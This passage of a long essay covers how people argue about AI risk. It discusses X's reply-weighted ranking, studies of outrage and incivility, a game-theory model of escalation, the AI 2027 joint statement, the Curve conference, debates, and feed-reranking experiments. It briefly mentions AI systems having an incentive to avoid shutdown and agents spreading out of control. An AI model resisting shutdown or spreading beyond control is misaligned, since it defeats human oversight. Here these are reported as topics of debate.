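The study was observational, and Epstein doesn't know why the effect was stronger for Democrats. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed the main point. Bier said predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, and that a change in July 2026 had cut it by an order of magnitude, though X gave no data for that figure. Bier also described the change as a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, but the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples the weight. The boost applies only to original posts by people who follow each other. Two AI researchers who follow each other to argue would also qualify, since the code doesn't check whether a reply is friendly.

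### How opponents read the insult

Ben was probably more amused than angry when he wrote about the loom. Ana's allies are unlikely to see it that way.

In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady and colleagues contacted Twitter users shortly after they posted about politics and asked how outraged they felt when posting. Other people then read the posts and estimated the writers' outrage. Readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported, especially readers who spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, people who saw feeds full of posts whose outrage readers had overestimated came to believe that the whole group was angrier and more extreme, and that hostile messages were more normal within the group.

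Some of the gap may come from writers understating their anger, since someone who has just called a stranger an idiot may not want to tell a researcher how angry they were. But the follow-up experiments don't depend on the writers' honesty. They also matter more here, because Ana's allies have less reason to answer Ben politely if they conclude from a few posts that his whole camp despises them.

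In replies to political posts on X during an American election period, both Democrats and Republicans were somewhat ruder to opponents than to allies. *Cross-Partisan Electoral Toxicity on X* (2026) measures the toxicity of these replies on a scale from 0 to 1. For Republican posts, the median was 0.263 when a Democrat replied and 0.164 when another Republican did. For Democratic posts, it was 0.237 when a Republican replied and 0.156 when another Democrat did.

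Although Republicans posted more hostile content, Democratic posts drew more toxic replies overall, largely because Republicans replied to Democrats more often than the reverse. Simple retaliation can't explain this. Individual conversations do tend to get worse after a toxic reply, as the earlier work on Twitter found, but how much abuse a camp receives seems to depend more on how many opponents reply than on how rude the camp was first. A polite safety advocate with a large hostile audience can still expect many insults.

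Posts designed to provoke get an angrier response. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) describes a program trained to recognize ragebait on X, using 18,558 Japanese posts, half of them ragebait. The posts it flagged spread faster than others, and their replies and quote posts contained much more anger, fear and disgust. The design of the posts doesn't explain all of this, because people who write ragebait tend to pick subjects that already upset people. Seeing that others are angry may add to the effect. According to *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, people feel a stronger urge to punish someone when they believe that others condemn that person too. A small group of critics can therefore attract more critics as more people see them. When X shows hundreds of quote posts, it is easy to believe that everyone is angry with Ana.

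### Learning from likes

Ben may have meant to insult Ana only once. Whether he does it again depends partly on what happens to his post.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. They trained software to recognize moral outrage and found that people expressed slightly more of it after getting more likes and retweets than usual for it. If someone who usually got five likes or retweets for a tweet got ten for an outraged one, their model predicted 2 to 3% more outrage on that person's next day of tweeting. The study doesn't show that these increases accumulate, but if they did, someone rewarded this way every day would express about twice as much outrage after a month.

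Observation alone can't prove that likes caused the change, because a worsening scandal could bring both more likes and more outrage. So the team also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, on a simulated Twitter. Participants who got more likes for outraged posts than for neutral ones learned to choose the outraged ones.

People also copied what was normal around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to likes, seemingly because they knew what their network expected without that feedback. So if Ben's circle on X already treats mockery as the normal way to discuss AI risk, hiding like counts may not change how he writes.

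This fits fairly well with Bor and Petersen's finding that hostile people know what they are doing. An ambitious person who can adjust their tone at will should also notice which tone works. But a 2 to 3% increase would turn a calm person hostile only slowly, so likes probably do more to keep hostile writers going than to create new ones.

### Two writers who could both stop

Ben and Ana might both regret where their argument is heading and still carry on. Suppose each can show restraint, by answering the other's argument, or escalate, by mocking the other's camp. The table gives invented numbers of new followers per week.

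| | Ben shows restraint | Ben escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana shows restraint** | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 5, Ben 30 |
| **Ana escalates** | Ana 30, Ben 5 | Ana 25, Ben 25 |

Ana gains 20 more followers by escalating, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. If followers are all they want, a public fight leaves both of them better off than a polite discussion because it draws a crowd, and only their readers lose.

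Most people who argue about AI risk presumably want something from the argument as well. Suppose each of them values a useful exchange as much as v extra followers, and they can have one only if both show restraint. Mutual restraint is then worth 10 + v to each. There are three possibilities:

- If v is below 15, both still prefer the fight.
- If v is between 15 and 20, both would prefer a truce, but each does better by breaking it. At v = 18, for example, a truce is worth 28 and a fight 25, but whoever breaks the truce gets 30.
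- If v is above 20, neither gains by breaking a truce, so it can last as long as each expects the other to keep it.

In the last case, Ana's best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do. If she thinks he will show restraint with probability q, then restraint is worth q(10 + v) + 5(1 − q) to her, and escalating is worth 30q + 25(1 − q). The difference is qv − 20, so she should show restraint only if qv is more than 20. Suppose a useful exchange is worth 30 followers to her, so v is 30. If she gives Ben an 80% chance of being civil, qv is 24 and she stays civil. If a week of angry posts persuades her that the chance is only 50%, qv falls to 15 and she attacks first. Ben may have been ready to talk all along, so overestimating the other side's outrage could start a fight that neither of them wanted.

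A crowd makes restraint harder still. Suppose Ana faces six critics, and one insult is enough to ruin the thread. Even if each critic has a 90% chance of being civil, the chance that all six are civil is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Ana's qv is then about 16, so escalating is again her better option.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which may be wrong. It assumes that followers reward escalation, but the studies of moral wording and out-group posts measured sharing rather than follower growth. Hostile Twitter users did have more followers than average in the data Rasmussen and colleagues analyzed, but they also posted more. The result also assumes that the writer's own side tolerates rudeness. An academic whose colleagues would be embarrassed by an insult has different incentives from someone whose income depends on being watched.

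Finally, the table leaves out how one exchange affects later ones. If Ana and Ben expect to argue every week for years, each has a reason to give up 20 followers now to keep the other civil later. That works only if they remember each other and nobody else interferes, which is much more likely in a small forum than among strangers on X.

### Stakes that keep the fight going

In arguments about AI risk, followers are only part of what is at stake. Strict regulation could cost an AI company billions of dollars. Safety organizations rely on donors who think the danger is real, and politicians on both sides have publicly committed to their positions. Many of the people behind the September 2026 backlash therefore have reasons to keep fighting even if their followers get bored.

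Reputations also discourage people from backing down. A researcher who has said for ten years that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, or that anyone who believes this is a fool, can't concede a premise without disappointing the people who follow them for saying it. If Ana admitted that early warnings were a bit more likely than she had thought, her risk estimate might fall only from 26% to 22%, but Ben could still quote the admission to his followers as a retreat.

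In many disputes, people eventually find out who was wrong. A football pundit who mocks a team on Friday may look silly by Sunday. Ana and Ben may have to wait decades, and if Ana is right and the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to give her credit. Suppose she spreads her 26% evenly over thirty years and he does the same with his 3%. She then expects a given year to pass without a catastrophe with a probability of about 99.1%, and he puts it at 99.9%. After one such year, a bystander who began by giving each of them an even chance of being right should give Ben 50.2%. After ten, Ben's chance would still be only 52%.

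Neither writer risks much by being overconfident about the conclusion, but their premises are easier to test. If Ben is right about early warnings, small and visible faults should appear before large ones, and people could agree in advance on what would count. Making a testable claim is riskier than joking about looms, though, because the claim can be proved wrong. An audience that mainly rewards mockery therefore gives both writers a reason to avoid the questions that could settle their disagreement.

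### Winning over bystanders

An advocate could accept all of this and still choose to fight. Suppose Ana never expected to convince Ben and wants the thousands of people watching to ask their representatives for regulation. If she thinks a catastrophe may be only years away, she has little reason to spend an afternoon finding a crux with one stubborn opponent. Ben can reason the same way if he thinks regulation will delay medicines that would save lives. The four measures of a good exchange track whether people are learning from each other, which neither Ana nor Ben is trying to do here.

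This is a strong argument because public anger is one way people enforce rules on powerful organizations, and Rost and colleagues analyze online firestorms as this kind of enforcement. Moral language that spreads mainly within one camp is useless for converting opponents, but it may be what a campaign needs to get its supporters to call their senators. Within days of Coxon's public accusation, dozens of members of Congress were asking for action. A balanced essay on six conditional premises probably wouldn't have had the same effect.

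But it is hard to say how much the accusation contributed, because Coxon was also an insider who gave up a job, his former colleagues backed him, and the public was already worried. The reward studies measured what people share, not votes, laws or lasting changes of opinion, so they can't show that insults move lawmakers.

Escalation can also lose an advocate allies. An alliance like the one between right-wing populists and left-wing senators in 2025 depends on neither side treating AI safety as the other party's cause. Posts that attack the other side's voters may attract followers but drive away senators whose votes the campaign needs.

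Advocacy also has to aim at the right policy. If serious faults in AI will show up early and on a small scale, a long pause might sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. If they won't, waiting for the first accident could be fatal. Ana and Ben need to know which is true before they know what to ask Congress for, and they won't find out by mocking each other. They could look for the answer in private and campaign in public, as some people try to do. This works only if what they learn in private can change what they say in public, even when their followers preferred the old message.

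## What face-to-face conversations about AI risk achieve

In April 2025, two teams published very different forecasts about AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and others, described AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. That November, after talking in person, members of both teams published a joint statement with eleven points of agreement. It is the best-documented case of opponents on AI risk meeting face to face.

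### How two rival teams wrote a joint statement

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini went to a two-day workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They spent the two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. More conversations followed, some at the Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, that October. Carlini wrote a first draft based on these talks, and the others rewrote it several times until they all accepted it as an account of their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

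The two teams first had to define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because people use the term differently and confuse each other. They took it to mean AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. The table summarizes the eleven points.

| Subject | What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
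| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology and spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within a decade | The world would not be normal at all | Whether it can come that soon, or needs slow feedback from real-world use |
| Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | AI will probably match experts on most existing ones within a few years | How much this reveals about real jobs |
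| Everyday tasks | AI may still botch a simple flight booking in 2029 | Whether developers will fix such faults within about ten years or need much longer |
| Overall importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards would hold against superhuman AI |
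| Critical systems | Current AI should not run them on its own | Whether people might safely hand over control later |
| Policy | Companies should disclose safety measures and accept audits, governments need more expertise, and wider use of AI is generally good | No dispute recorded |
| Secret, rapid self-improvement | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether automating AI research would cause rapid improvement at all |

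The first two rows come close to identifying a crux. The AI 2027 team accepts that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it arrives within the next decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think it is, because they expect AI to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it isn't, because the main obstacles, in their view, lie outside the laboratory, where a smarter system can't remove them.

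The statement also does well on accurate understanding, because both teams approved its description of both positions. Each team has therefore seen its own view described in words it accepts, which is true of very few people who argue on X.

There is much less evidence that anyone changed their mind. Since publishing their scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen have moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. But they attribute the change to events and a better forecasting model, not to the talks.

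Some of the agreement was also easy to reach. Both teams call it "possible" that AI will outscore human experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Someone who puts the chance at 20% could sign that, and so could someone who puts it at 80%. Both teams could also be wrong. They expected that in early 2029 AI systems would probably still be unable to discover new science on their own. Four months after the statement came out, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, already cited new contributions by AI systems to theoretical physics. Those contributions cast some doubt on the forecast, though the systems may not have made them on their own.

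### Why a middle ground is hard to find

While the teams were still working on the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they doubted anyone could find a position halfway between the two sides. They think each side has a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support each other, so someone who takes half of each may end up contradicting themselves. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

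The AI 2027 team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and sees the pair's lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing such scenarios makes sense only for people who already share the AI 2027 team's worldview.

Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar problem with a long written reply by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote AI 2027. Alexander treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they don't think it would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They had also predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution on the African savanna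 wouldn't necessarily have made humans the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about what people can do with training and tools, not about what their brains evolved to do. After several readings, they still couldn't tell where he agreed with them and where he didn't.

Longer posts may not fix arguments about AI risk. Alexander had plenty of room, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought he was writing in good faith. They still decided not to answer point by point, because they thought they would probably misunderstand him in turn.

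They offered to hold a moderated conversation instead, as they had done eight to ten times with other people in the past year. They find it much easier to understand each other live, as the research on grounding would predict. They also edit these conversations before publishing them, which makes it easier to ask stupid questions. This second advantage comes from privacy more than from speech, so a live broadcast would lose it.

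Narayanan and Kapoor's pessimism about a middle ground is consistent with the eleven agreements, because two worldviews can predict nearly the same next few years and support many of the same policies while implying very different futures. A compromise about what drives AI progress would be much harder. Still, a reader who can't decide which worldview is right can give each a probability without contradiction, and this often leads to a middling forecast.

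### The mood at the Curve

About 350 people attended the Curve in 2025, including AI company researchers, safety campaigners, accelerationists, political advisers and journalists. They met in a cluster of converted houses, often in rooms the size of a living room. Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, describes the mood as convivial and "slightly doomy", and found almost everyone pleasant and relatively humble. Helen Toner, who heads CSET, recalls toasting marshmallows at a firepit while having two conversations at once, one about whether bears can learn to juggle and the other about a plan for building safe superintelligent AI.

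Kapoor and Kokotajlo held a joint session on what they agreed about. Both thought that the size of the coding tasks AI can handle alone might quadruple within a year, and that there is a wide gap between laboratory progress and real-world use. They still disagreed about recursive self-improvement. The session helped at least one listener, Pariser, better understand the normal-technology view, and Pariser came away thinking that people often misread it as a prediction of slow progress.

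Other attendees reported something similar. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, Sabrina Ross of Meta writes that people who fear AI and people who welcome it often start from the same facts but differ over pace, control and trust. That fits the podcast study, in which less than a fifth of the root disagreements were about facts. Joe Allen, who writes against AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, arrived determined to resist the other attendees' company but enjoyed himself. But the organisers collected these comments from only a few attendees, and people who had a bad weekend may have been less likely to contribute.

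Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* gives a more mixed account. Few people at the conference took cheap shots, even on child safety, a subject that invites them. But attendees deeply distrusted each other. Many had been on opposite sides of the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. In private conversations, people discussed a deal in which Congress would pass safety rules for advanced AI and, in return, override the state laws that accelerationists dislike. Leicht met few people who would have refused this deal, but many wondered whether the other side would keep its word, or whether their own side could get more by cheating.

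Leicht also doubted that the good manners would last outside the conference, where politicians and campaigners are rewarded for whatever plays well in a 30-second clip. Within weeks, safety advocates published a divisive call to prohibit superintelligence, and angry posts about Anthropic and a new California AI law spread on social media. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote a thoughtful post about his disagreements with the safety movement, and many safety advocates replied just as thoughtfully.

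The backlash of September 2026 came less than a year later, which suggests that Leicht was right to worry. The backlash doesn't show that the conference failed, because nobody knows whether people who had attended behaved better than people who hadn't. A researcher could find out by comparing attendees' posts on X before and after the conference with those of similar people who were invited but couldn't come, over the same months.

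### One-to-one interviews with AI researchers

People who go to the Curve already care enough about AI to spend a weekend on it. Vael Gates's *Interviews* covers conversations with a broader group of 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Those who agreed to talk may still have been more curious than those who didn't.

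The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when AI might match people across most kinds of work, then presented two arguments for concern. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Of the 97 researchers, 55 called the first argument valid at some point, and 55 said the same of the second. These counts are generous because they include people who also called the same argument invalid.

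Five to six months after the interviews, which lasted an hour or less, Gates e-mailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

But these numbers are self-reports, which people gave to the person who had interviewed them. The interviewer also didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed. Of those who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. For the rest, a lasting effect could mean that they later accepted the argument or that they became surer it was wrong.

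What people say in a friendly conversation can also be a poor guide to what they do afterwards. Thirteen interviewees said they might be interested in working on alignment, but none later reported taking any new action because of the interview. Gates also couldn't easily tell how many people had changed their minds during the interview. Of the 58 who were asked and answered, 24 (41%) said they had, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If all the other interviewees would have said no, the figure is 25%.

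The biggest weakness is that the interviews had no control group. AI improved quickly in the months between the interviews and the follow-up, and a researcher who had grown more worried might have credited a memorable conversation for a change caused by the news. Gates could have randomly chosen half the researchers for interviews and sent the others the same arguments in writing. If both groups had then answered the same questions about AI risk months later, the difference between their answers would have shown what the conversation added.

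### Debates in front of an audience

Staged debates put opponents face to face but also give them a crowd to win over.

In the Munk debate of 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, and about 40 minutes of open discussion followed. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Support fell to 64% afterwards, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the opponents as winners by a swing of three points.

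That swing is nearly worthless as evidence. Von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by e-mail. It is unclear how many did. If 500 randomly chosen members of the audience had voted each time, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about a third of the time. Even an exact result would give only the net change, and with these totals, anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience could have switched sides.

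The content of the debate is more informative. The four speakers often talked past each other, although they sat on the same stage and could have asked what the others meant:

- LeCun said there was no existential threat because developers will solve the problem in time. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge a threat so that someone would solve it. Both sides could hold these views while agreeing about how hard the problem is.
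- The motion gave no date and named no particular kind of AI, but the speakers spent much of their time on whether today's language models would lead to superhuman AI within a few decades.
- They kept moving from whether the threat exists to what governments should do about it.
- Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. That is a reason to ignore a very small threat, but it doesn't show that the threat is small.

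LeCun and Mitchell also had different reasons for opposing the motion. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that he knew roughly how to keep it obedient. Mitchell thought it wasn't coming in the foreseeable future. So Bengio and Tegmark had two disagreements to resolve, and evidence that settled one would not have settled the other. An evening is too short to resolve both, and forecasters who disagree about AI risk have needed weeks of structured discussion to work through their differences.

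Von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, thinks they had much stronger arguments and that Mitchell was dismissive. A commenter under Von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and regretted that Tegmark had been invited. Von Wendt had also reported that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50%. This misunderstanding was not caught at the live event, but Bengio corrected it in the comments. He said the figure was an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI, based on a show of hands at a workshop, and Von Wendt fixed the post.

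The debate between Connor Leahy and "Beff Jezos" in early 2024 was longer and went better. Leahy runs an AI safety company and wants strict limits on AI development. Beff Jezos is the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of effective accelerationism. They talked for well over two hours, and the moderator rarely interrupted. Leahy pointed out that they had fairly similar views of how the world works. Verdon asked several questions that Leahy struggled to answer. Both said afterwards that it had been a good discussion. It still had some of the faults of a debate. At least one listener on the safety side complained that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones, which made it hard to tell what he was defending.

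The truce ended once Verdon was back on X. He accused Leahy of grandstanding, returned to posting mocking memes and suggested that Leahy had called for violence, when Leahy had been explaining that societies limit competition by forbidding people to kill each other. During the debate, Verdon had pointed out that the example was badly chosen but hadn't seemed worried by it.

This is only one case, but it involves the same two people discussing the same subject in two settings. It fits the idea that people use hostility where it benefits them. The debate had an audience too, so an audience alone can't be enough to make people hostile. One difference is that Leahy's supporters were also watching the debate, while on X Verdon was writing mainly for his own followers. Another is that Leahy could answer any distortion within seconds during the debate.

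The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied shows how easily an audience's views can shift when it hears mostly one side. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case for expecting AI to cause catastrophe. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies keep developing it largely unimpeded.

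| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was also unusual, since its median before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The study had no control group, some people may have felt pressure to agree, and the speaker was one of its two authors. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

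It makes sense for newcomers to become more worried after hearing a strong argument for the first time. But many would probably have become less worried after an hour with LeCun. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Spending an hour on a subject with one speaker gives them some reason to change their estimate, but not much reason to feel sure of it.

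### Experiments with political opponents

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people who disagree about AI risk to talk to each other or not. Political scientists and psychologists have run similar experiments with people who disagree about politics.

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired strangers who supported opposing American parties and had them talk by video call about randomly assigned topics. When the partners described their idea of a perfect day, they came to dislike the other party's supporters much less, but the effect faded over the following months. Talking about their disagreements, such as why each supported their own party, had no detectable effect on their dislike. Neither kind of conversation made people more supportive of democratic norms.

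If the same is true of AI risk, the conversation about juggling bears may have created more goodwill at the Curve than the one about superintelligence. That goodwill might make a later argument easier, though the experiment didn't test this. The fading also matters for a conference that meets once a year. If goodwill halved every two months, to use an invented rate, less than 2% would be left by the next meeting.

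In three experiments reported in *Misplaced Divides?*, Wald, Kardas and Epley (2024) had Americans discuss divisive subjects with someone who agreed or disagreed with them. People underestimated how pleasant the conversation would be, especially when they disagreed, partly because they didn't expect to find so much common ground. The three people at the CSET workshop made a similar mistake when they expected strong disagreements about the near future.

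The two results are compatible, because a conversation with an opponent can be nicer than someone feared and still leave their opinion of the opponent's party unchanged. But both studies mainly measured feelings. Neither shows whether people found the premise they disagreed on or had good reasons for any change of mind.

### Who attends and what they avoid saying

The most obvious objection to these success stories is that the people in them were unusually willing to talk. The organisers of the Curve picked their guests carefully. At the 2025 conference, attendees could put a pin on a chart to show how important they expected AI to be. Only one of the dozens of pins was as low as electricity and the internet, and the person who set up the chart had put it there as an example. So hardly anyone who placed a pin expected AI to be only as important as electricity, a prediction many people outside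 the conference would consider bold.

Selection can't explain everything, though, because the same people sometimes did better in conversation than in writing. Narayanan and Kapoor failed to understand Alexander's essay but made progress in live conversations, and Verdon was civil to Leahy in their debate but not on X. Other things changed besides the format, since Narayanan and Kapoor were dealing with different members of the AI 2027 team, but it would be odd if the format had made no difference.

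Politeness is a more serious problem, because it can make a conversation seem better than it was. One attendee at the Curve told people that he worked for a rogue AI and was helping autonomous AI agents to spread. They reacted with polite confusion, and apparently nobody asked him why. People who expected AI to transform everything and people who expected it to level off tended to go to different sessions, where each group took its own assumption for granted. Like Ana and Ben in the exchange about railways, they could get along without finding out where they disagreed. The CSET workshop avoided this by asking participants to look for disagreements. Agreement means more when people have spent two days trying to disagree and failed.

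Many people avoid the subject in person altogether. One safety researcher tells fellow passengers on planes that the job involves stopping untrusted AI systems from misbehaving, but doesn't mention that the systems might try to kill everyone. Wald and colleagues' results suggest that such conversations would often go better than people fear, but this researcher avoided the subject out of tiredness rather than fear, after five years of hearing the same objections from newcomers.

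Talking to people one at a time is slow. Gates's 97 interviews took between 65 and 97 hours, not counting the time spent arranging and transcribing them. That is roughly two hours of conversation for each person who reported a lasting effect. Coxon's thread took far less time to write and reached far more people. An advocate who wants a new law this year may reasonably decide that interviews can't reach enough people.

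A private agreement also leaves out nearly everyone it affects. If safety advocates and accelerationists at the Curve had agreed to their bargain over state AI laws, voters in those states would have had no say in it. Pariser reports that union leaders' members already complain about them dealing with AI companies at all. People who weren't there have no particular reason to trust a deal just because the people who made it liked each other.

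After talking in person, the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, which helps because readers can see what each side conceded and hold them to it. The statement leaves out the two days they spent trying and failing to disagree, which might have taught readers more about how to argue. A recording could have shown this, but Kapoor and Larsen might have been slower to admit that they agreed if they were being recorded.

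## Whether changing the online format improves disagreement

Few people can spend two days at a workshop with someone who disagrees with them about AI risk, so most of the argument will stay online. It might go better if people could write longer posts, X sorted posts differently, people could argue without an audience, or software helped with the wording. Researchers have tested all four changes, mostly on American political arguments, but nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on arguments about AI risk. The closest examples are a public exchange of letters, a project in which forecasters argued for weeks, and a forum with two kinds of vote.

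### Longer posts

In November 2017 Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters for nearly everyone at once, which left no comparison group. In *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019) instead looked for a sudden change that November on top of any gradual trend. They used software to analyze 358,242 replies to American politicians, written between January 2017 and March 2018. Replies became less uncivil, more polite and more constructive, but empathy and respect were declining.

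It isn't obvious why the change worked. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022) cites early research showing that few people wrote long tweets right after the switch, and that people write more tersely and abbreviate more when they are short of space. Perhaps people had cut polite words first to fit the old limit, and 20 extra characters were enough to restore phrases like "I think".

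Another event that November could have changed the tone, and the data end about four months after the switch. The politicians probably answered very few of these replies, so the study is better evidence of how people address a famous stranger than of how two people argue. It is also weak evidence about the much longer posts that paying users can now write on X, since doubling the length of a very short post is different from allowing an essay.

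Lelkes concluded from the result, in the Annenberg School's *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, that platforms should change their technology instead of banning people. He argues that bans don't work because banned users can easily open new accounts and their supporters carry on without them. One modest improvement in tone is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and platforms could both ban people and change the technology.

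Early results from a change in format may not last, as the quote post shows. *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016) studied the feature when it was new and found far fewer insults in quote posts than in older ways of responding. People used them much like replies, to discuss and often to agree, and the posts spread political talk beyond the writer's usual circle. But early users were unusually active and had been on Twitter longer than most, and the researchers wondered whether trolls would eventually start using the feature too. Critics now use quote posts to mock opponents in front of their own followers.

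### Reordering the feed

X's ranking favors posts that draw replies, including angry ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a different order without X's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they had 1,256 American users install a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. When someone opened the "For you" feed, a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what people saw. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

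The team left every feed unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, added more of them for others, and left the control groups' feeds alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

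These effects are small and have wide margins of error. The true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the second saw only 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount in opposite directions. Adding a few hostile posts might affect feelings as much as removing many, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

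Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For up to six months around the same election, they randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of X, Facebook and Reddit to normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party.

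| Alternative feed | What it did | Reduction in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not clearly different from zero |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging stereotypes | Showed liberals and conservatives holding unexpected views | Not clearly different from zero |
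| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | Not clearly different from zero |
| Add news | Inserted articles from credible outlets of varied politics | 0.044 standard deviations |

Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten outcomes, which gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. But all five feeds reduced polarization at least slightly, which makes a fluke less likely. The feeds had no detectable effect on empathy for the other party or on support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, but they spent about 19 seconds more per day on X, so concern about time spent need not stop a company from trying this.

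Stray and colleagues summarize earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that switched people to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources. None of these changes, which altered the order or origin of posts regardless of how hostile they were, had an effect on polarization. Experiments that targeted hostile content had more success, although simply adding news also had an effect in the Stray team's own work.

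Two other experiments measured something closer to understanding. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a controlled experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues changed how software chose which of each other's answers Americans saw. Some versions made beliefs more accurate and less polarized. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports on a feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users. People who saw it had a more accurate idea of how others discuss politics, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. Such a feed could matter for Ana and Ben, since Ana attacked first only after a week of angry posts had made her doubt that Ben would be civil.

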